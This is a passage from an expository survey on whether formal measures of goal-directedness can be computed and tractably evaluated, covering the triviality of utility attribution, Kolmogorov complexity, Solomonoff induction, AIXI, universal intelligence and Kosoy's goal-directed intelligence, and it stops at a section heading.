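# Computability and tractability of formal measures of goal-directedness

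## What the measures try to capture, and what computing them can require

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves some goal. People ascribe goals readily to one another and to animals, hesitantly to thermostats and hardly ever to falling stones. A goal-directedness measure replaces these judgements with a rule that assigns a system a number, or a yes or no, for how far its behaviour aims at some goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for wanting such a measure. The standard philosophical theory of agency is based on actions explained by goals and other mental states, and many concerns about harm from artificial intelligence are about systems that pursue goals. The several existing measures differ greatly in what they require. Some need little more than a record of behaviour. Others need a working model of the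 system's surroundings, or the power to alter those surroundings, and a few depend on a quantity that no computer program can calculate.

### A mouse and the intentional stance

MacDermott and colleagues use the running example of a mouse at the centre of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can see where it is before it moves. If the mouse goes towards the cheese every time over many rounds, most observers would conclude that it is after the cheese. A mouse that always goes left also gets the cheese in half of the rounds, but the cheese does not seem to affect its choice. A third mouse, which goes towards the cheese in four rounds out of five, falls between these two. A useful measure would put the three in order without assuming anything about what a mouse wants or feels.

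The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to do without that view. On his account an observer may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict what the system will do. He called this strategy the intentional stance, and described it, in a passage that Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, quote, as interpreting a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent". Its rival is the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics and the constitution of the thing. (Dennett also described a design stance, which Orseau and colleagues leave aside.)

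Three of Dennett's examples, as discussed by Orseau and colleagues, illustrate the comparison. A thrown stone follows a parabola. Someone who supposes that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that curve, so Newton's laws give a better account. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The goal-based description is much simpler for the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can pick a strong move from the board position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The network only reacts to its input, as the thermostat does, so being reactive does not rule out having a goal.

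These measures don't settle whether a thermostat really has a goal. Some textbook writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others, including the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, reject the label. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) take neither side. They study when a system behaves as if it were an agent, leaving open what else true agency may require. Most other measures in this literature can be read the same way, as giving results about which descriptions fit a behaviour and how well.

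### Policies, utility functions and two kinds of environment

The mouse's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action, given what it has observed. In a single round, it can see the cheese on the left or right and move left or right, so there are four deterministic policies, which involve no chance: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. The mouse that heads for the cheese four times in five has a stochastic policy, which assigns probabilities to moves. Over many rounds, a policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so Orseau and colleagues define it as a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action.

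A utility function makes a goal precise by scoring outcomes or whole histories. For example, "get the cheese" becomes a score of 1 for a round that ends with the cheese and 0 for one that ends without it. A policy is optimal for a utility function in a given environment if no other policy has a higher expected score there.

Defining an expected score requires a model of the environment. The most common is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the mouse example, the state consists of the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and the route the mouse took to its square does not matter. An MDP is deterministic if the current state and action determine the next state with certainty. Most MDPs assign a reward to every step and take the sum as the utility, but a modeller can also put all the value on the final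 state, as the Alignment Forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* does.

The same grid becomes harder if the mouse cannot see. In a second example from MacDermott and colleagues, the cheese lies at the far left or the far right, and the mouse knows neither the cheese's position nor its own. Before each move, it can only smell which direction the cheese is in. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the system sees only in part. To act well in a POMDP, the mouse has to use its observations to form beliefs about the hidden state, so the model suits work that formalises beliefs as well as goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) uses it because it supplies hidden states to have beliefs about, a goal in the form of rewards, and a standard of optimal action given the beliefs. The hidden states in that paper are part of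 the interpretation and need not exist outside the mathematics, so a system can count as consistently pursuing a goal even if its beliefs about the world are entirely wrong.

### Why some goal fits every policy

Every policy is optimal for some utility function, so defining a system as goal-directed when its policy is optimal for some utility function would make every system goal-directed.

Any deterministic policy, however pointless, is optimal for some utility function over histories. One such function gives 1 if every action in the history is the action the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy scores 1, the highest possible score, and a system that departs from it scores 0. The policy is therefore the only optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations the system never meets. For the mouse that always goes left,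 the utility function gives 1 for going left. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

Stochastic policies pass too, by a cheaper trick. If every outcome has the same value, then every policy is optimal, as *a simple toy coherence theorem* points out for the case where only the final state counts. A mouse that tosses a coin is a perfect servant of indifference. It would be natural to rule this out by demanding that the policy be the only optimal one, and McGregor and colleagues worked out what that demand achieves. They treat goal and believed environment as a single object, with success as an event that the system tries to bring about at least once. Their theorem is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some such object exactly when it is deterministic. A stochastic policy fails because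 it is a mixture of deterministic policies, each of which would do equally well. A deterministic policy always succeeds because the theorist can attribute to the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would destroy all hope of success for good. Demanding a unique optimum thus separates mice that toss coins from mice that do not, and separates nothing else. (Even this line shifts when memory is limited, since a forgetful system's best policy can be a random one.)

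Their version also shows that fixing the goal as "get the cheese" and leaving only the beliefs open does not save the definition. The mouse that always goes left is still optimal if the theorist credits it with the belief that the cheese is always on the left, whatever it seems to see.

The same argument appears in a dispute about advanced AI. Coherence arguments hold that a system which avoids certain self-defeating choices must act as if it maximised expected utility, and some writers infer that a highly capable system would pursue goals in the ordinary sense. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this inference fails because any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out the objection, and Grace notes that others had made the underlying observation before him. The objection is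 sound, but it shows only that optimality for an arbitrary utility function carries no information about a system, and leaves open whether optimality for a utility function of some limited kind does. McGregor and colleagues, who proved the strongest form of the result here, suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must do exactly what it does would rarely if ever be helpful. They also grant that their framework cannot yet rank that explanation below a better one.

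### What a restriction buys, and what it costs

The results change when the utility function is limited to what happens to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues observe that only three utility functions then remain, ignoring differences of scale: a preference for having the cheese, a preference for not having it, and indifference. The results for the four deterministic policies are as follows.

| Policy | Rounds that end with cheese | Goal about its own moves that it alone serves best | Goal about the cheese that it alone serves best |
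|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | all | move towards the cheese | have the cheese |
| Away from the cheese | none | move away from the cheese | not have the cheese |
| Always left | half | move left | none |
| Always right | half | move right | none |

Goals about the mouse's moves admit all four policies, and goals about the cheese admit two. The result now agrees with the first impression of the mouse that always goes left, but it depends on the choice to consider the cheese. If the left side of the grid is warmer and the mouse likes warmth, a measure based only on the cheese will miss that goal. Allowing goals about the system's own actions makes the result trivial again, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output text would reveal little.

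Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random choice does, restricts the variables in this way. The paper mentions a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. Suppose a mouse makes a thousand left-or-right moves through a maze. A utility function that rewards exactly those moves has to list them, which takes about a thousand bits if they have no pattern, while "reach the cheese" stays short however long the maze is. Other definitions use a baseline of outcomes and credit the mouse only with results that were unlikely to come about anyway, so it gets little credit for ending up on a square with cheese if nine squares in ten have cheese. Still others look at how the system responds to interventions, which set a variable from outside to see what else changes. For example, an experimenter can slide the cheese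 to the other side and watch whether the mouse turns round.

Most of the difficulty of computing a measure comes from the restriction. The unrestricted definition takes almost no computation, since a program that prints "yes" gives the right answer for every system. The contrived utility function requires no search for a best policy, because its best policy is the one already under study. Once the goal has to be about the cheese, someone must work out the best route to it, which is a hard problem in a large environment. A penalty on complexity requires the length of the shortest adequate description, and the standard notion of that length, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object), is uncomputable. A baseline requires the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen, and interventions require someone who can move the cheese.

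Biehl and Virgo instead restrict the inside of the system, which they model as a machine with internal states. They ask whether each state can stand for a belief so that the beliefs change by Bayes' rule as inputs arrive and the outputs are optimal given the beliefs. The machine's dynamics then limit which interpretations are possible, but they do not exclude the empty case, since a POMDP with a single hidden state and the same reward for every action fits any machine. This approach therefore also needs a further condition on which POMDPs count.

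### Four obstacles

A measure can be out of reach in four different ways, and the remedies for them differ.

In the most severe case, a quantity is uncomputable, meaning that no program returns the right answer for every input, however long it runs. Suppose a laboratory builds robot mice, each controlled by a program, and wants a checker that reads any such program and reports whether the robot will seek the cheese. No such checker can exist. If it did, one could turn any program into a controller that first runs that program to its end and then heads for the cheese. The robot would seek the cheese if the original program eventually stops, and would stand still forever otherwise. The checker would therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

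A quantity is intractable if a program could compute it but would need time or memory that grows too fast with the size of the problem. The mouse that navigates by smell has two possible smells on its first move and four possible sequences of smells by its second, so a deterministic policy has to choose a move in each of six cases, and there are 2 to the power 6, or 64, such policies. A program could try all 64, but with ten moves there are 2,046 cases, and the number of policies has 616 digits. Good algorithms avoid listing policies. In an MDP, where the mouse sees the whole state, an algorithm can work backwards from the last move and treat each state once per step. This helps until there are too many states, and a world with a hundred yes-or-no features has about 10 to the power 30 of them. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure may well be intractable in settings with many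 dimensions.

Sometimes each calculation is easy but the measure requires many samples. Twenty rounds are usually enough to tell a mouse that heads for the cheese four times in five from one that chooses between two directions at random. But suppose the measure depends on how often a random mouse would find the cheese in a maze with thirty left-or-right junctions and a single correct path. An experimenter who can only watch random mice may need about a billion runs to see one success. Anyone with a plan of the maze can calculate the probability, 1 in 2^30, without watching any.

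The last obstacle is a measure's access requirement, which is what it must be given besides computing time. For example, a recording of a hundred rounds in which the cheese always lay to the left and the mouse always went left fits a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that always goes left equally well. Telling them apart requires a round with the cheese on the right, no matter how much computation is done on the recording. Authors differ in how much access they assume. McGregor and colleagues assume that the theorist knows the entire policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it has never received. Biehl and Virgo assume knowledge of what happens inside the system, which they call a strong assumption. MacDermott and colleagues don't need to see inside the system or have an explicit causal model, but they do need to run other policies in the same environment, so observational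 data alone is not enough.

A single measure can face several of these obstacles. McGregor and colleagues compare their framework with inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a system's reward function from its behaviour. Even when the environment is known, that problem takes a lot of computation and has too many solutions. They expect that inferring goals and beliefs together from the policy alone would be computationally infeasible. They can ignore this difficulty only because they prove results about attributions of goals and beliefs and never try to compute one.

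### Rice's theorem and its limit

The robot mice example is an instance of Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers every non-trivial property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. No program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a given property of this kind. The proof is the argument about the checker, with another property in place of cheese-seeking. The same argument covers measures that return a number.

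By the triviality argument, every program is optimal for some utility function, so this property is decidable. But Rice's theorem applies to any behavioural definition that includes some programs and excludes others, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it meets such a definition.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it allows one that works for a great many of them, including every program a laboratory cares about. It also doesn't apply to finite objects. A neural network with fixed weights and a bound on the length of its input has finitely many possible inputs, so one could in principle run it on each of them, record the outputs in a table, and read any behavioural property off the table. Strictly speaking, the same holds for every physical computer, since its memory is finite. The theorem would apply to a network that could read and write an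 unlimited external memory.

Representing a system as a finite table helps little with a measure defined in terms of shortest programs, because no general method finds the shortest program that prints a given table. For the other measures, it makes the computation possible in principle, but the amount of computation required can be very large. For example, a language model that chooses from 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) and accepts inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens has about 10 to the power 4,699 possible inputs.

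## Definitions that rest on uncomputable simplicity

Several definitions rule out contrived goals by penalizing complexity, so that a policy counts as goal-directed only if a simple goal explains it. They usually measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable and has to be approximated. A score that averages over many environments stays fairly accurate under approximation, but a score that depends on the single shortest program does not.

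### The length of the shortest program

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a binary string x as the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed reference machine print x. The reference machine must be universal, meaning it can run any program that an ordinary computer with unlimited memory could run. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A string recording a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Any policy, utility function or environment that a program can compute also has a K, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

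Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed amount. If machine B needs a 5,000-bit interpreter to run programs written for machine A, then a string's K on B is at most 5,000 bits greater than its K on A. This hardly matters for a string of a trillion bits, but for a goal as short as "reach the cheese", the fixed amount may be larger than the goal's K.

A short proof by contradiction shows that K is uncomputable. Suppose some program computes K. A second program could contain the first, go through all strings in order of length, and print the first string whose K is above one million. If the second program is 50,000 bits long, it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The argument works however long the program for K is, because the threshold can be raised with little added length. Going from a million to a trillion,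 for example, adds only the few bits needed to write the larger number.

The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). A computer could improve this bound by running all programs side by side, a step at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length reaches K(x) after a finite time, but there is no general way to tell when, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet print x. K can therefore be approximated only from above. If a second procedure approached it from below, the two bounds would meet and K would be computable.

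Measures of goal-directedness usually need a difference of two complexities, such as the complexity of a policy minus the complexity of the goal that explains it. An estimate of K(a) − K(b) falls when the search finds a shorter program for a and rises when it finds one for b, so it never gives an upper or lower bound. No method can approach every such difference from one side. A method that did so from below would approach K(a) from below when b is the empty string, which is impossible. A method that did so from above would approach K(b) from below when a is the empty string, which is also impossible. The estimate eventually converges, but we can't tell how close it is.

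### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is a simplicity prior, a distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. It assigns each string x the probability M(x) that the reference machine's output begins with x when its program consists of random bits. Each program that produces such an output contributes 2^(−n) to M(x), where n is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program adds about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. M is also a theoretical ideal of prediction, because its predictions converge to the correct ones for data from any computable source.

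Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how far Solomonoff's prior M is from being computable. M(x) can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's share once it has printed x. But M is not computable. If it were, a program could compute M and print, at each step, a bit to which M assigns a probability of at most one half. M would then assign the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t). But because a program of fixed length prints the whole sequence, M must assign its first t bits at least some fixed positive probability for every t, which contradicts that bound when t is large.

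Predicting the next bits requires their probability given the previous ones, which is a quotient of two values of M. Leike and Hutter prove that this quotient is limit computable, meaning that some program produces guesses that converge on the right value. They also prove that no program can produce guesses that converge on it only from below or only from above. The quotient resembles K(a) − K(b) because the logarithm of a quotient is a difference. Leike and Hutter also study a variant that excludes programs whose output stops after finitely many bits. On some reference machines, that variant is not even limit computable.

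AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the same kind of prior over environments. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine. If it were computable, there would also be a computable environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward once the agent does anything else. In that environment, AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own course of action, while its prior still gave some weight to the environment in which departing from that course is rewarded. AIXI would therefore eventually do something other than what AIXI would do, which is a contradiction.

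AIXI as usually defined, with an unlimited future, is not limit computable either, at least on some machines. One cause is ties, because it is harder to establish that two actions have exactly equal value than to find the better of two unequal ones. The other is that the traditional formula counts only the rewards in futures where the environment never ends. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that achieves nearly the best value, and counts all rewards, is limit computable. They regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal meant to guide practical research.

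| Quantity | Computable | Approximable from one side | Limit computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity K(x) | no | from above | yes |
| Difference K(a) − K(b) | no | no | yes |
| Solomonoff prior M(x) | no | from below | yes |
| Solomonoff prediction of the next bits | no | no | yes |
| AIXI with an unlimited future, traditional formula | no | does not apply | no, on some machines |
| Nearly optimal AIXI, all rewards counted | no, on some machines | does not apply | yes |
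| Nearly optimal policy in a known computable environment | yes | does not apply | yes |

The last row shows that a program can plan to any desired accuracy in a known, computable environment, as long as distant rewards count for less and less. The uncomputability therefore comes from the prior over all possible environments.

### Universal intelligence and its dependence on the reference machine

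The best-known measure built on this prior is one of intelligence. Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in μ. Each environment defines a goal, since it determines what earns reward. An environment whose shortest program has 20 bits can add at most about a millionth to the score.

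Υ measures competence at goals that someone else sets, which is different from goal-directedness. Few machines are more plainly directed at a single goal than the chess computer Deep Blue, but Legg and Hutter give it a very low score because it is of no use outside chess. They score it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. Later definitions use the same ingredients as Υ and have had to deal with its two weaknesses.

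One weakness is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, without some such restriction, the choice of machine can completely change the ranking. The construction starts from any computable policy, such as "always go left", and adds an environment that behaves like the original mixture of all environments while the agent follows that policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates from it.

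Suppose that this environment has a weight of 0.5 and the original mixture a weight of 0.005. The two predict the same observations for an agent that keeps going left, so experience never changes the ratio between their weights. Any other move therefore has an expected value of at most 0.0099, and AIXI goes left as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. McGregor and colleagues used the same belief to make every deterministic policy uniquely optimal, so choosing the machine this way reintroduces the triviality argument.

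The dogmatic prior gives every environment some weight, so it counts as a universal prior. It reduces the weight of the other environments by a factor of 200, which corresponds to about eight bits of program length. Eight bits is a negligible change in K, but Υ has K in the exponent. Leike and Hutter conclude that under a suitable prior any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, which has the highest possible score under the original prior, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. They therefore consider Legg-Hutter intelligence entirely subjective.

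*Universal Intelligence* also weights simple environments heavily. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or below, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

### A sampled approximation

The other weakness, that Υ is uncomputable, has proved less of an obstacle. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a working test whose result they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoid K by drawing programs at random, bit by bit, and running each one as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the sampling supplies the weights, and the agent's average reward estimates its score. All programs that produce the same environment count towards its weight, whereas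 the original formula counts only the shortest.

They chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. To deal with programs that never halt, they gave each environment 1,000 computing steps per round of interaction and discarded programs that needed more. About 90 per cent of programs stayed within the limit. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determined whether the sign of its rewards was reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

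Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs per test. With episodes of 100,000 rounds, the ranking matched their expectations. From lowest score to highest, the agents were a random agent, one that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of actions from experience) in order of increasing sophistication, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. On shorter episodes, all scores fell and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn.

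The ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape, the order of observation and reward, or the time limit. However, these are small changes to one machine, and Leike and Hutter's work concerns large ones. Legg and Veness call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure, though they are somewhat reassured that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

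Sampling works here because Υ is an average. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so an environment that the sample misses, or that the time limit removes, can change the score by no more than its own small weight. This doesn't require knowing the complexity of any particular environment, and AIQ does not determine it. Doing so takes far more computation. According to Legg and Veness, an earlier test, the C-test, had to run more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single program of 15 symbols.

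### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a measure of goal-directedness itself that uses complexity differently. She asked whether a system's policy alone could show that the system has a goal and what that goal is. Every policy is optimal for some contrived goal or belief, so she requires the policy to be much more complex than the goal and belief that explain it.

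Let ζ be a prior, here a set of beliefs about how the environment responds to actions, and let U be a utility function. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some ζ and U such that every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + K(U) + g.

D(ζ) is the complexity of the prior. In words, there must be a goal and a set of beliefs that take few bits to state, while every policy that serves the goal as well as π takes at least g bits more.

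Kosoy defines D(ζ) as the relative entropy between the Solomonoff prior and ζ, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This is a weak safeguard because, with the two distributions in the order she uses, D(ζ) is at most one bit for an even mixture of the Solomonoff prior and an arbitrarily elaborate dogma, and a policy could be hidden in the dogma. The definition does what she intends if D(ζ) is instead the length of the shortest program that computes ζ or approximates it from below. D(ζ) is then very small for the Solomonoff prior. The examples that follow use this reading.

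A contrived utility function gives a g of about zero because its description contains the policy. For the mouse that makes a thousand moves without any pattern, K(π) and the complexity of the utility function that rewards exactly these moves are both about 1,000 bits. The inequality covers π itself, since π does as well as itself, so g cannot exceed a small constant. A utility function that is indifferent between all outcomes also gives about zero, because "always go left" then does as well as any other policy and takes only a few bits to describe.

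A commenter objected that a short piece of code turns any policy into a reward function for following it, so the simplest reward function need never be much more complex than the policy. Kosoy agreed about that reward function, and replied that this is why it adds nothing to g. Some policies also have a much shorter utility function, and the definition gives these policies a high g. The definition can therefore rank explanations, which McGregor and colleagues could not do.

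The same reasoning seems at first to leave no policy with a high g. "Do whatever is optimal for this U under this ζ" is itself a program, only slightly longer than U and ζ together. If a mouse knows its maze, a program that contains the maze and the goal can compute the best route, so no route through a known maze has a g above a small constant. Even a perfect Go player gets almost no g for winning at Go because, as Leike and Hutter note, exhaustive search of the game tree solves Go given unlimited computing power.

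Kosoy at first concluded that the definition needed limits on computation, but then found an exception in the Solomonoff prior. This prior is a mixture of computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so no program can compute the optimal policy under it. A simple goal combined with this simple prior can therefore require a policy of any complexity. In this unbounded version, which does not penalize computing time, policies have a high g when they do well in environments they do not know in advance.

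Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if its g is infinite. Such a policy must be uncomputable. If an n-bit program computed it, the policy would be among those it is compared against, with a complexity of at most n, so its g could not exceed n. Every system that runs on a computer therefore has a finite g. Changing the reference machine shifts a finite g by at most a constant and does not affect which policies are perfectly goal-directed. This is an advantage over Υ, and it holds because g adds complexities and never puts them in an exponent. The constant could still be larger than the g of a simple system, so the advantage applies mostly to very complex systems.

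### Putting a price on time and memory

In the bounded version Kosoy replaces K by a complexity C that also charges for computation. She represents a policy as an automaton with finitely many internal states, whose step from one state to the next is carried out by a circuit, and the circuit is in turn the output of a program. C is a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which reflects the time that each step takes
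- the memory that the automaton needs
- the time that the program takes to produce the circuit
- the memory that the program needs to do so

The weights set how much each term counts relative to program length, which has a weight of 1. For a learned policy, producing the circuit corresponds to training, and running it corresponds to use after training. Times enter as logarithms. Trying all combinations of n bits takes about 2^n steps, the logarithm of which is n, so at a weight of 1 a brute-force search adds about as much to C as writing the n bits into the program. A distribution over POMDPs in which a higher C means a lower probability replaces the Solomonoff prior.

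Suppose, for example, that a cheese store opens only if a mouse enters one particular sequence of 1,000 left-or-right moves, and that the mouse has one attempt. The store checks the sequence with a scrambling formula that is quick to evaluate but that nobody knows how to run backwards. Suppose also that the mouse enters the right sequence, and that it takes 300 bits to describe the formula, the rest of the environment and the goal together.

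In the unbounded version, this mouse has a g near zero, because a program of little more than 300 bits does as well by testing all 2^1,000 sequences against the formula before its first move. In the bounded version, that program has a complexity of about 1,300, because its running time adds about 1,000. A program that stores the sequence outright has a complexity of about 1,000. If no policy that opens the store has a lower complexity, the mouse's g is about 700. The bounded version thus gives a higher g than the unbounded version to a policy that embodies the solution to a hard problem with a short statement, and it can do the same for a strong Go player.

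Penalizing running time also makes C computable in principle. A program with a low C must be both short and fast, so a search for the lowest C has only finitely many programs to try and can stop running each one after a bounded time. But with a limit of 1,000 bits, there are about 2^1,000 programs to try. Kosoy listed as an open problem how hard it is to evaluate g, given either the policy as a black box or a description of it as a program. She also asked how hard it is to produce a policy with a given g.

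(If the goal and the prior are held fixed, g is essentially Eliezer Yudkowsky's optimization power, a measure of how rare it is for an outcome to be as good as the actual one, with policies in the place of outcomes.)

### Why a large g is hard to certify

A theorem Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s partly answers Kosoy's question for the unbounded version. It applies to any formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check) that proves no falsehoods about complexity. For each such system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x, even though this is true of almost all long strings.

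The proof resembles the one for the uncomputability of K. Suppose the axioms, a proof checker and a search routine fit into 100,000 bits. A program built from them can search all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above 200,000, and then print that string. If such a proof existed, this program of little more than 100,000 bits would print a string that needs more than 200,000. Hence the system contains no such proof, and L is at most 200,000.

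A proof that π has a g of at least n also proves that K(π) is at least n, because π is one of the policies the inequality applies to. Chaitin's theorem therefore limits how large a g can be proved within a given formal system. Stronger axioms raise this limit by roughly the number of bits needed to write them down.

Suppose an auditor has a one-gigabyte neural network and a short program that runs it. Their combined size is an upper bound on the network's complexity, so its g is at most about eight billion bits. If the ceiling is 200,000 bits, no proof can show that g exceeds 200,000, whatever its true value. Experiments cannot settle the question either. A thousand failed attempts to find a shorter equivalent policy are some evidence that none exists, but the next attempt could succeed and lower the upper bound on g by any amount. Omitting an environment from a sample changes Υ by at most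 that environment's small weight, whereas finding a single overlooked policy can remove nearly all of a system's estimated g.

Chaitin's argument does not carry over to the bounded version, where an exhaustive search would settle the matter. The obstacle there is the lack of methods to prove that a problem has no quick solution. In the cheese store example, g was about 700 on the assumption that nobody can run the formula backwards quickly. Cryptography relies on unproven assumptions of this kind. If someone found a quick way to run the formula backwards, the mouse's g would fall even though the mouse had not changed.

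### Whether simplicity picks out the right goal

Even if we could compute K, choosing the simplest explanation might give the wrong goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised this objection in 2018, in work on inferring the preferences of people who do not always act rationally. They describe a person's behaviour using a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, with any mistakes and biases included. An observer sees only the policy and wants to recover both the reward function and the planner.

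Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want cheese and plan perfectly. It may equally well hate cheese and always choose the worst action by its own preferences. Or it may want nothing, with a planner that sends it to the cheese whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity does not favour the sensible first pair.

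Any planner-reward pair that produces the policy also describes it, so no pair can be simpler than the policy by more than a constant. A pair with no goal, whose planner just contains the policy, is more complex than the policy by at most a constant. The same is true of pairs that combine a perfect planner, or a perfectly bad one, with a contrived reward function. All these empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible pair may well be more complex, because it separates what a person wants from how the person errs, and the policy alone does not contain that information.

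Kosoy's definition avoids the empty pairs because it fixes the planner: it always compares a policy with every policy that serves the goal at least as well. If the mouse is assumed to hate cheese and to do as badly as possible at avoiding it, every policy does at least as well, including the shortest, so g is at most zero. The same happens if the mouse is assumed to want nothing. With the contrived reward function, the complexity of the goal cancels the complexity of the policy.

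More than one goal may still remain. Kosoy conjectured that a high enough g determines a policy's goal for practical purposes. If two pairs of goal and prior both give a policy such a g, acting optimally on the second pair should serve the first goal almost as well as acting optimally on the first pair. A commenter replied that two utility functions could still share an optimal policy, so the behaviour would not reveal which was the true one. Kosoy answered that she does not need the true one, since the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, possibly with more computing power than the observed system has.

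She has since said that she thinks the conjecture is false as stated, though another version might hold. Her reply is convincing against the empty explanations, because comparison with competitors eliminates them whether or not the conjecture is true. It is weaker on the case that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann. The conjecture is about policies that are very hard to match, and a person who makes many errors may be easy to match when judged by their real goals. For such a policy, g does not guarantee that the best-scoring goal is the person's real one.

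### Weakness in place of simplicity

Another response is to replace simplicity with a computable quantity. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) proposes one called weakness. Bennett objects to AIXI because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and because AIXI's performance depends on the reference machine. He attributes the second problem to the interpreter between the agent's program and the world.

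Bennett describes a task by a set of rules. The rules of chess, for example, fit every game of chess, whereas a list of past games fits only the games on the list. Weakness measures how widely a set of rules applies, and so how many tasks one could complete with it. Bennett's agent chooses the weakest set of rules that fits past experience, whereas AIXI prefers the shortest model that fits it. His agent does so because the weakest set adds the fewest restrictions beyond what the examples require. He reports a proof that maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for the best generalisation in his framework, and experiments in which weakness did better than description length.

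The proposal is computable because Bennett assumes that a finite stock of elementary programs is enough to describe any task. That leaves finitely many sets of rules, and a computer can go through them all. The same assumption would make many versions of description length computable too, so the proposal's computability comes more from finiteness than from weakness. Bennett acknowledges that the computation still takes a lot of computing power and suggests that domain-specific assumptions could make it manageable.

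He also claims that weakness is objective, since his framework treats agent and environment as parts of one system with no interpreter between them. But someone still has to choose the elementary programs, and a different set can change how widely a given rule applies. This choice looks much like the choice of a reference machine. Weakness is also a criterion for how a system should learn a task from examples. Using it to measure goal-directedness would require a further rule for when a system's behaviour counts as pursuing the task.

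## Comparing an agent description with a device description

Kosoy's measure depends on how much longer a policy is than the goal that explains it, and overlooking one short program can invalidate the result. Orseau and colleagues also contrast a short goal with a long mechanical description, but they compare how well each predicts the system's recorded actions. They calculate the probability that the system is an agent, which is higher when "it pursues some goal" predicts those actions better than "it follows some rule for reacting to its inputs". The most general form of the definition is uncomputable, but the form they ran on a small grid requires computing only a few factorials once the best moves are known.

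### Two mixtures and a posterior

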